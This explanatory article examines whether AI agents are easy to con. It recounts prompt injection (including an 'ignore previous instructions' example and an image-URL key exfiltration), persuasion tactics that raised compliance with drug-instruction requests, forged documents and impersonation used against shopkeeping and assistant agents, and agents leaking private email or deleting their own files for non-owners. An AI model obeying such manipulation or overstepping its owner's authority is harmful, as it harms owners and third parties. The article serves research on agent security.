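# Does weak social understanding leave capable AI open to human manipulation?

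## What is the claim that capable AI is easy to con?

Developers train large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next piece of a text from what came before it. They then train the models further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. A model becomes an agent when it has tools that let it act, for example by sending messages, buying goods or changing files. Companies use agents in customer service, where they deal with strangers, some of whom lie.

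A common view is that capable AI systems may be good at mathematics or code but lack the social sense people use to tell when a stranger is lying, so anyone with a decent story can con them. Nobody seriously disputes their mathematical ability. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that by 2025 models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Their gullibility is harder to establish, partly because people who complain of it often mean quite different failures.

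### The drive-through worker

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay for IEEE Spectrum by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, makes the case that capable AI is easy to con with a thought experiment about a drive-through restaurant. A customer orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but Schneier and Raghavan write that language models regularly do this sort of thing.

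On their account, several layers of defence protect the worker. One is instinct: people judge tone, motive and risk from very little information, and they grow careful when a loss would be large or impossible to reverse. Social learning adds to this a memory of who has helped and who has cheated, and emotions such as gratitude and anger push people to treat each accordingly. Then there is the institution. A restaurant trains its staff in procedures and approvals, and tells them whom to ask when something odd comes up. (This last layer asks very little of the worker's judgement of character. Somebody who reads people badly can still follow a rule about the cash drawer.)

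Schneier and Raghavan also describe an "interruption reflex", in which a person stops working on autopilot and looks again when something feels off. What feels off depends on context, which they divide into what the worker sees and hears, who is making the request, and what is proper in the job. These can conflict. A worker who sticks to the rules in front of a furious customer may break them because a boss said so.

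People can still be conned, and the essay gives a grim example. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and convinced managers over long calls to strip-search their employees. Good con artists work slowly so that they can change how the target understands the situation before they ask for anything.

Even so, Schneier and Raghavan judge current models "far more gullible than people". They say that models regularly fall for flattery, appeals to what everyone else thinks and false urgency, tricks that in their view would not fool a third-grader. One of their examples is a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. This is barely a con, since the customer did not need the system to believe anything false and a cap on order size would have stopped him. They offer no measurements for their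 comparison with people, so it is an expert impression that needs testing against cases and experiments.

The cash-drawer line is an example of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction although the sender has no authority to instruct it. The sender need not be talking to the model. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, described an attack in which planted instructions led an AI system to find API keys (the passwords programs use with one another) in a Google Drive account and send them out inside the web address of an image. He concluded that no agent was secure against such attacks. The 2026 essay stretches the term to cover users who persuade a chatbot to break its own safety rules, for example by asking for dangerous instructions as part of a story.

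### Theory of mind, vigilance and gullibility

The "social sense" in the common view corresponds roughly to what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and use them to predict or explain behavior. The usual illustration is the Sally-Anne task, a short story about two girls. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The task is to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

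She will look in the basket. The psychologist Alan Leslie (2000) points out that predicting this requires knowing both that she wants the marble and where she believes it is. If she didn't want the marble, there would be no reason to expect her to look anywhere. A listener who ignores her belief and goes by what he knows will say "the box", which is where the marble is. Children get this right by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994). The story is one version of the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict what a person with a false belief will do.

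Keller and Eisenmann explain that deliberately deceiving someone requires understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Detecting deception seems to require the same skill. Suppose Anne wants to keep the marble and tells Sally that a boy ran off with it. It would help Sally to ask what Anne knows, what Anne wants, and what Anne would like her to think. The standard task doesn't test the ability to detect deception, because the listener watches the marble move and the narrator is honest, whereas the target of a con is in Sally's position, outside the room and dependent on what other people say.

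The skill that Sally now needs is better called vigilance, which means telling which information from others to accept and which to reject, given their competence and motives. The idea comes from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), who argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people could not rely on communication as heavily as they do without it. In their view, incompetence is a smaller worry than deception, because other people are wrong no more often than we are, but they have their own interests and sometimes benefit from misleading us.

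Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People can walk close to strangers without fear because everyone watches everyone else a little, and watches more closely when somebody starts to lurch. Sperber and colleagues also separate understanding a message from accepting it. A listener can understand what a speaker wants him to believe and still decline to believe it.

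Gullibility is the failure of this guard, which means accepting claims or requests that the available evidence gives good reason to doubt. Whether people are gullible is disputed. *How Gullible Are We* (Mercier, 2017) reviews a long tradition that portrays humans as too deferent and prone to accept harmful messages, and argues against it. Mercier reads the experiments as showing that people check what they hear against what they already believe and adjust their trust to the speaker's competence and goodwill. So the human standard that Schneier and Raghavan hold models to may be fairly high, despite the police-officer hoax.

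An agent that refuses everybody is not vigilant either, and a count of successful cons alone would make it look perfect. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation*, deal with this by borrowing a measure from signal detection theory, the statistics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. They took questions that a model answered consistently, some rightly and some wrongly, and had a simulated user push for a different answer. Call *H* the share of conversations in which the model gives way when the user is right, and *F* the share in which it gives way when the user is wrong. Sensitivity is then

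*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that gives way 90% of the time whoever is right scores zero. So does one that gives way 5% of the time whoever is right. A model that yields to 84% of correct users and 16% of mistaken ones scores about 2. A separate number, the bias, records how ready the model is to yield overall.

Among the seven models that Basta and colleagues tested, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small models from the Ministral family stayed below 0.9 under every kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, gave way in 96 to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. A claim that AI is gullible therefore needs to specify which model it means. The test also used exam questions, where the model can rework the problem, which is seldom possible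 when a stranger is lying to it.

### Three premises

Taken apart, the common view makes three separate claims:

1. Models understand people poorly.
2. Poor understanding of people makes an agent easy to con.
3. This persists as capability grows.

Schneier and Raghavan come close to claiming that models have poor social understanding when they write that models see tokens (the chunks of text a model works on), "not hierarchies and intentions". Keller and Eisenmann describe a literature that is still split over whether tests of theory of mind support this view.

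There is a respectable argument that an agent with poor social understanding is easy to con. To guard against a speaker's motives, one must first work out what they are, and *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), a paper on how language models reason about teachers' intentions, states that such reasoning fundamentally relies on theory of mind. But this means only that one kind of vigilance depends on theory of mind. It doesn't follow that an agent with plenty of it will be safe, or that one without it must be easy to con, since the restaurant's rule about the cash drawer protects good and bad judges of character alike.

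Although the essay is known as a warning, it leaves open whether models will get better at moving between contexts as they grow more sophisticated. It does argue that recognising context cannot be reduced to the one type of reasoning at which models currently excel. If so, progress in mathematics or code would not automatically improve their ability to recognise context. Others forecast that this weakness will disappear as models become more capable.

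### Three ways to con an agent

A successful con by itself is weak evidence for any of these claims. Suppose a restaurant chain has an agent that answers the phone and can issue refunds. A caller falsely claims to be a branch manager and tells the agent to send $400 to a customer's new account before the customer leaves. The agent pays, much as shopkeeping agents have given discounts to customers with a good story. We can learn little from the payment alone about what went wrong.

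Perhaps the agent misread her. She stumbled over the name of the branch, had no order number, and answered more sharply with each question, and the agent put all of it down to a busy evening. It had this evidence and weighed it badly. The common view is about this kind of failure, and the obvious remedy is better theory of mind.

Perhaps, though, the agent could judge her correctly but didn't act on that judgement. Shown a transcript and asked whether this caller is likely to be the manager, it would say no, yet it paid when she made the request by phone. Schneier and Raghavan themselves note that a chatbot will say no if asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in experiments where a second model advised an agent. The agents rated harmful advice well below helpful advice,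 yet receiving harmful advice reduced their success at the task by about 41 percentage points on average. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports the same pattern with documents, where models reliably detect fabricated statistics in isolation but treat them as valid when combining several sources. More skill at reading people would do little for an agent like this, because it already has the skill and doesn't use it.

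It is also possible that nothing in the call gave the caller away. She was fluent and friendly and knew the real manager's name, and the agent had no number to ring back and no record of the manager's voice. A person would have had the same few sentences to go on, and even a gifted judge of character might well have believed her. The agent needed a way to check her identity, such as a call-back number, a code, or a colleague to ask.

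Basta and colleagues tested something like the repaired version in a second experiment. A customer-support agent could change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification, and simulated users pressured it to make the change, sometimes by claiming authority. Five of the seven models never made the change in 960 unverified conversations each, while they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Llama was one of the five, even though it had given in easily over exam answers. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of which involved a claim of authority. The thirty scenarios were simple and all came from one template, and for nearly every model the researchers kept only those it handled correctly without pressure. Still, the simple check was strikingly effective, given how much the models had differed in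 their ability to discriminate.

The boundaries between these failures are somewhat blurred. If the agent had a number to call but didn't call it, it could have checked, so the fault lies in how it read the caller or in what it did with that reading. An agent with no number can still refuse or pass the call to a human. A stranger's request for money is itself some reason for doubt, so an agent that couldn't check has a better excuse for believing the caller than for paying her.

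Schneier and Raghavan do not separate these causes. They describe a kind of misreading when they write that models flatten context into similarity between texts. They also complain that developers build models to please and without an interruption reflex, which fits an agent that could have judged correctly and paid anyway. They add that trusted commands and untrusted input reach a model through the same channel, so it can't reliably check who is giving the orders. Finally, they say a model makes the decision itself where a drive-through worker would say "let me ask my boss", and this overconfidence could fit under almost any of the causes.

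They also sort the causes by who might fix them. They write that overconfidence and eagerness to please are training choices, that the missing reflex is an engineering deficiency, and that resistance to prompt injection will take fundamental advances in AI science. They say scientists do not yet know how much of the whole problem is inherent in the way language models work and how much comes from the way developers train them.

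## How have people conned AI agents in practice?

The best-documented attempts to con an AI agent took place during Project Vend, an experiment at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to know whether a model could run a business for weeks without much help. It worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, to put one in charge of a staff shop built around a small refrigerator, and published an account of the experiment in June 2025.

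The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers on the web, kept notes, and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The trial ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to the business magazine Inc.

### Discounts and tungsten cubes

Customers soon found that they could get lower prices by asking. Claudius handed out many discount codes and let other customers cite them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without doing any research. Buying a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, puts the loss for the month at about $200.

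Very little of this was deception. An employee who openly asks for a cheap cube isn't lying. Claudius also did badly when nobody was pushing it, in ways that better judgement of character would not have prevented. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that staff could get the same drink for free from a fridge next to it.

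At least one trick did rest on a lie. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, told CBS News that one of his staff had got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had already promised a discount. In its first months the agent had no proper customer records, and the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it may well have had no good way to check. If it found no record of the promise, it could still have refused the discount.

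Claudius was offering Anthropic employees 25% off when one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A missing check doesn't explain this, since Claudius could describe the problem correctly and still didn't act on it. It may simply have forgotten, though, as Anthropic lists memory among the main difficulties of the set-up. Anthropic guessed that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests. Claudius did refuse when staff tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances.

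Claudius was certainly easy to manipulate, but nobody ran the same shop with a human in charge, so we can't tell how much easier it was to manipulate than a person. The customers were also insiders having fun, who lost nothing if a trick failed. They might have been more restrained with a colleague whose job depended on the shop's takings.

### Procedures and a boss

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. They had customer records, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

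Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering requests for new products. It quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. This requirement resembles the restaurant's rule about the cash drawer.

Supervision by a second agent helped less. The agent, named Seymour Cash, set sales targets for Claudius and ruled on financial requests. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled while store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius's decisions.

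Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts. It is hard to tell how much each change helped, because the models, tools and prompts all changed over the same months and the staff had grown tired of asking for deals.

They had moved on to other tricks. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", the suggestion of a colleague named Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive. The people running the project had to step in. Claudius could have checked the claim by asking the supposed voters on Slack. It is harder to say whether it misjudged the employee or never considered whether the claim was true, because nobody separately asked it how plausible the claim was.

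Some of the other failures only look like gullibility. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents didn't know that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and many human shopkeepers wouldn't have known either. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law.

### The newsroom

Anthropic lent the shop to journalists for a test that the company didn't control. The three-week test began in mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine by hand, described it in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

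The first version again used Sonnet 3.7. It kept strictly to the rules while only a handful of people could talk to it, but then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One reporter, Katherine Long, sent more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a day on which everything was free. A colleague, Rob Barry, then told it that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. There was no such rule, but Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5 (for "marketing purposes"), a live fish and several bottles of wine, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

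After a week the journalists got the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it turned down price cuts and special orders. Then Long produced two forged documents. The first described the business as a public-benefit corporation set up partly for the enjoyment of the Journal's staff. The second was the minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed these on to Cash. After the two agents discussed them, Cash gave in and everything was free again.

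The forged minutes named people in the Slack channel as board members, so an agent could have checked the document by asking any of those people whether they had attended a meeting. In the text that To Vima carried, Stern calls the minutes obviously AI-generated and Barry's rule clearly fake, so a person in the same position would probably have had doubts. The agents had evidence and either misread it or passed over it.

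Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another cause. A model can lose track of its goals and rules as instructions and conversation pile up. On that account, Claudius forgot its task more than it misjudged Long. Graham added that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use. The journalists needed a more elaborate fraud to fool the newer version, but each version was tested only once, in one newsroom, and the journalists had a week's practice by the second round.

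The amount an agent loses is a poor measure of its gullibility. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent cryptocurrency tokens worth roughly $450,000 to a stranger online who had asked for about $320 to treat an uncle with tetanus. The agent's maker, pashpashpash, explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the agent was toying with people for amusement and meant to send about $300 worth. But a restart had erased its memory of a large gift of the same tokens, and it sent everything in its wallet. Even if the agent believed the stranger's story, that would explain only the $300 or so it meant to send.

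### Strangers and owners

An agent that works for one person has much less reason to oblige other people than a shopkeeper has to oblige customers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested whether such agents would oblige other people anyway. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage, a command line, and access to the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, and twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break the agents.

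In seven of the eleven case studies, people got an agent to do things that its owner had not authorised and often would not have wanted. The other four involve no real con. Two agents talked to each other for an hour, large attachments overwhelmed a mail server, a model provider cut off answers about Hong Kong politics, and one agent taught another to download papers.

Sometimes people only had to ask. Two agents, Doug and Mira, ran commands and moved files for a researcher who didn't own them and gave no clear reason. Another agent, Ash, took a little more persuading. A researcher named Aditya had sent it an email that was lost through a technical error. He turned down every remedy Ash proposed and accused it of breaching privacy, and it apologised. He then said time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages in a particular format. Ash sent him 124 records, most of which had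 nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine emails between other people.

Aditya faked urgency, and Ash may well have been fooled by it, but he never pretended to be Ash's owner. Even if the urgency had been real, an assistant should not have handed over other people's mail. Ash lacked a firm idea of whom it worked for, or the habit of acting on one. Shapira and colleagues call this the absence of a "stakeholder model", and observe that the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively.

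A third case better fits an agent that judges correctly but fails to act on its judgement. The researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of an invented owner. An outsider asked the agent Jarvis for the Social Security number, and it refused. When the outsider asked it to forward the whole email instead, it sent everything, including the number. Jarvis had refused to give out the number moments before, so it clearly could tell that the number was sensitive.

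The case closest to the refund caller involved impersonation. A researcher changed their Discord display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no memory there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and it accepted a new administrator. Ash could have checked the user ID again, but nothing made it do so in every conversation.

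In another case, a researcher with a genuine complaint dismissed each of Ash's apologies as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the server. In a slow form of prompt injection, another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules stored in a document that the researcher could edit later. Ash refused the instructions planted there about half the time, and the researcher reworded them until it complied.

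Some attacks failed. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher flattered its technical skill. Doug and Mira both rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and to have lost his accounts to an impostor. They were right, but they checked only by asking Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy, and a thief would have said yes. They also rejected every other proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts would have been locked out. They behaved like an agent that refuses everybody, which was the right response only because the claim happened to be false.

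Shapira and colleagues divide the failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may need a different design. They count an agent's lack of a private workspace as contingent. They regard prompt injection as fundamental because commands and data share one channel, and they put the editable rules and the impersonation in the same category. They admit that the boundary is blurred. For example, they say that writing the owner's permanent ID into Ash's instructions would partly solve the impersonation problem on Discord, but not on platforms without a reliable ID. They also write that several of the failures could be read as deficits in theory of mind, but leave the question open.

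The study doesn't show how often any of this happens. It was meant to show that such failures exist, which takes only one successful attempt, and the researchers didn't document every failed one. They also went against the advice of the makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. The makers say that it isn't meant for several people to use at once and that untrusted people should not be able to communicate directly with an agent.

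### A controlled test of persuasion

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). Each prompt asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to do one of two things it ought to refuse, either insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. To measure how much each principle added, every persuasive prompt was paired with a control of similar length and tone that made the same request without it. Each prompt and each control ran 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations.

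Persuasion roughly doubled GPT-4o-mini's compliance with requests for insults and drug instructions, from 33.4% to 72.1%. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (Schneier, 2025) reports that compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drug instructions.

The same team later called that study preliminary and ran a larger one. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in writing before they answer. They asked about six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It was higher with the persuasive prompts for every principle in every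 model, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 pairings.

Persuasion raised compliance by 16 percentage points in the newer models, compared with nearly 39 in the older one. The easy request for an insult doesn't explain the difference, since the older model's compliance rose by 38 points on the drug question alone. But the substances also differed, and the researchers picked ones that the newer models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. All three newer models were also among the smaller and cheaper ones their makers offered. The original team ran this follow-up, so an independent replication would still be useful.

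The effect varied widely between persuasion techniques. Commitment, which means getting agreement to a milder request first, raised compliance from 47% to 83%, while liking raised it from 19% to 26%. Compliance with the control prompts also ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on the story or format surrounding the question. That range is wider than the average effect of persuasion, which suggests that these models react strongly to all sorts of framing, including framing that nobody designed to persuade.

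It isn't obvious that any of this counts as a con. A user who asks for something mild and then for something worse hasn't lied. Some of the prompts attribute the request to a character in an imaginary scene, which the model has no reason to take as fact. The experiment measures how far social cues move a model to comply, not how easily it believes a falsehood. Meincke and colleagues report that the models sometimes recognised attempts at persuasion, including flattery, and described them in their written reasoning. A model that recognises flattery and complies anyway has understood the speaker correctly. The researchers suspect that the susceptibility comes from patterns absorbed in training and lies beneath the explicit reasoning.

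### Fake bargains

By late 2026 all of these models had successors. Slobodan Manic, who writes for No Hacks, tested nine newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 14 and 15 November 2026. The Russian site iXBT described the results in *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) ("AI agents buy fake discounts in 37% of cases"). The models chose Christmas presents from invented online shops. In 3,240 of the simulated purchases, one offer was a fake with a perfect rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price a quarter or a fifth of the normal one. A candle with 39,000 reviews might cost $6 beside similar candles at $24 to $40.

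The models bought the fake 1,202 times, or 37% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 never bought it in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5, from the same company, bought it 60% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon bought it 16% of the time. The user's instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. The models bought the fake 19% of the time when the user stated no preference and 53% of the time when the user asked for the best value. They also bought it much more often when it was at the top of the list than when it was further down.

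In 315 cases a model remarked that the offer looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the item anyway. These 137 purchases are direct evidence of agents judging correctly and not acting on it, but they make up only 11% of the fake purchases. In the rest the model voiced no suspicion, either because it had none or because nobody had asked for its opinion. The models couldn't inspect the goods, but they could have asked the user about the odd price, and none did.

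The test involved no actual payments, and Manic used the bare models, without the extra checks that a finished shopping app may have. Nobody talked to the models or pressured them, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle someone like Katherine Long. Opus 5.5 avoided every fake, but the test didn't measure whether it would accept real bargains. It may have identified the fakes, or it may reject any price that far below the others, including a real clearance price.

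## How well do language models do on theory-of-mind tests?

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the best language models handled false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-old children. In the version he published in 2024, he tested eleven models on forty tasks he had written for the study. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4, solved 75% of them, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) compares to the level of six-year-olds. Kosinski thought that either models now had theory of mind or psychologists had to rethink the tests they had used on children for decades, and he preferred the first explanation.

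In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. When GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

### Small alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied the same month by changing a few words in the test. In one version the bag is transparent, but it still contains popcorn, and Sam still reads the label "chocolate". This version should be easier than the original because Sam can see the popcorn, so there is no false belief to keep track of. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

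Other changes had the same effect. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark, like John, would think the cat was in the basket.

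The model's errors varied with the prompt. When asked what Sam loved eating, it leaned towards popcorn in the transparent version. An earlier draft of the paper had reported the opposite, and Ullman traced the difference to a stray double space in his prompt. He argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average. For example, a program that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely at 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers, so a score of 99% would be misleading.

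Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story a little at a time to find where models failed. Models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work in which spelling out such physical implications removed many of the errors. So at least some of the errors came from misunderstanding the physical situation and had little to do with reasoning about minds.

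### GPT-4 against people

False belief is only one part of theory of mind, and neither Kosinski nor Ullman tested people alongside the models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 on five tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories", whose characters say things they don't literally mean. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions, and about 50 people took each test. For the four already published tests, the researchers also wrote new items with the same logic, in case the models had seen the old ones in training.

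People and language models all scored close to perfect on false-belief tests. GPT-4 scored higher than people on tests of irony, hints and strange stories, but clearly lower on tests of faux pas.

In a typical faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. Only two of 349 responses wrongly claimed that the speaker had known.

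Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to work out what Lisa knew. It might think of several possibilities but be unable to rank them. Or it might rank them correctly and still refuse to commit itself. To find out, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then got every item right, which points to excessive caution. (A pedant could defend its first answer, since the story never does say what Lisa knew.)

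Follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 had the opposite problem, a bias towards assuming that the speaker didn't know. It had outscored people on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one session. But the right answer to the key question in that test is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always gives this answer gets full marks.

An agent with GPT-4's habit might say that a suspicious caller's identity is unclear, even though it would call her story unlikely if pressed. Anyone who read only the first answer would miss that judgement.

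Strachan and colleagues also tested GPT models and 757 people on alterations like Ullman's. The models did badly again, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman's changes may be less trivial than his title suggests, and a model that fails one isn't necessarily doing worse than a person would.

### False beliefs in 2026

Most current models are reasoning models, trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four of them in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model. All four got full marks on the Sally-Anne task, and all but Grok also did so on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes.

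The researchers then wrote new stories modelled on Ullman's altered ones, because models may have seen the originals in training. In one, Jake himself puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude took the test twice, getting full marks on ten of the fourteen questions with reasoning switched on and on four with it off. With reasoning off, it first said that Jake believed his own false label, but corrected itself as soon as the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mainly helps a model find an answer it could already give.

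Every model still failed two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves, and then Adu comes back into the room. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see that it is on the suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The four reasoning models earned full marks on none of their 16 answers to this story and one with see-through containers, compared with 34 of 40 on the other altered stories.

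De Haan and colleagues suspect that these two stories require the reader to picture the scene, which people do without noticing. The wording may also be partly to blame. In Ullman's version the returning character looks around the room, but here he only enters it, and the story adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Someone who takes the question to be about the moment he walks in could reasonably answer "the chest". De Haan and colleagues didn't test people, so it is hard to tell how many would give that answer.

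GPT-5 does better than people on false beliefs in one respect. Adults who know where an object is overestimate the chance that someone who doesn't know will look there, a bias called the "curse of knowledge" that the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom demonstrated in 2007. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave GPT-5 their task and found no such bias, in a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). This advantage applies to predicting people who know less than the model does, but the target of a con usually knows less than the con artist.

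### Beliefs about beliefs

Higher-order theory of mind is reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first-order, "Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second-order, and so on. Deception uses it because a liar has to keep track of what the victim believes about the liar.

Winnie Street and colleagues at Google and elsewhere tested language models' theory of mind with seven handwritten stories and true-or-false statements about them. They reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM reached adult or near-adult levels. They call the hardest statements sixth-order, though they count the reader as one of the minds involved.

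Questions with long chains of "thinks that" can be easier than they look, though. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and all of them knew the others were watching, the answer is where the cake went, so a reader only has to follow one event.

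To measure how much reasoning a question really needs, You and colleagues take its chain of people one step at a time: Amy, then Amy and Ben, then Amy, Ben and Carol, and finally all four. For each of these shorter chains they find the latest event in the story that settles what it believes. If *s*₁ is the event for the first person alone, *s*₂ the event for the first two, and so on up to *k* people, then the effective order of the question is

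*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}|,

the number of different events in the list. A question has full effective order when *r* = *k*, so that every layer rests on an event of its own.

In the Sally-Anne story, for example, suppose the question is where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is. Anne's belief about the marble comes from moving it to the box, and her belief about Sally comes from having watched Sally put it in the basket. A different event determines each person's belief, so the effective order is two. If Sally had stayed and watched the move, that one event would determine both beliefs and the effective order would be one, even though the wording of the question would be the same.

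Few existing questions meet this standard. You et al. checked Hi-ToM, a widely used test, and found that only three of its 120 fourth-order questions had full effective order. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question about fewer people, or was the object's actual location. In Street's test, no statement above the third published level had full effective order, and some stories stated the nested belief in a single sentence. The near-adult scores that models got in 2024 are therefore weak evidence of deep reasoning about other minds, and the adults' scores probably are too.

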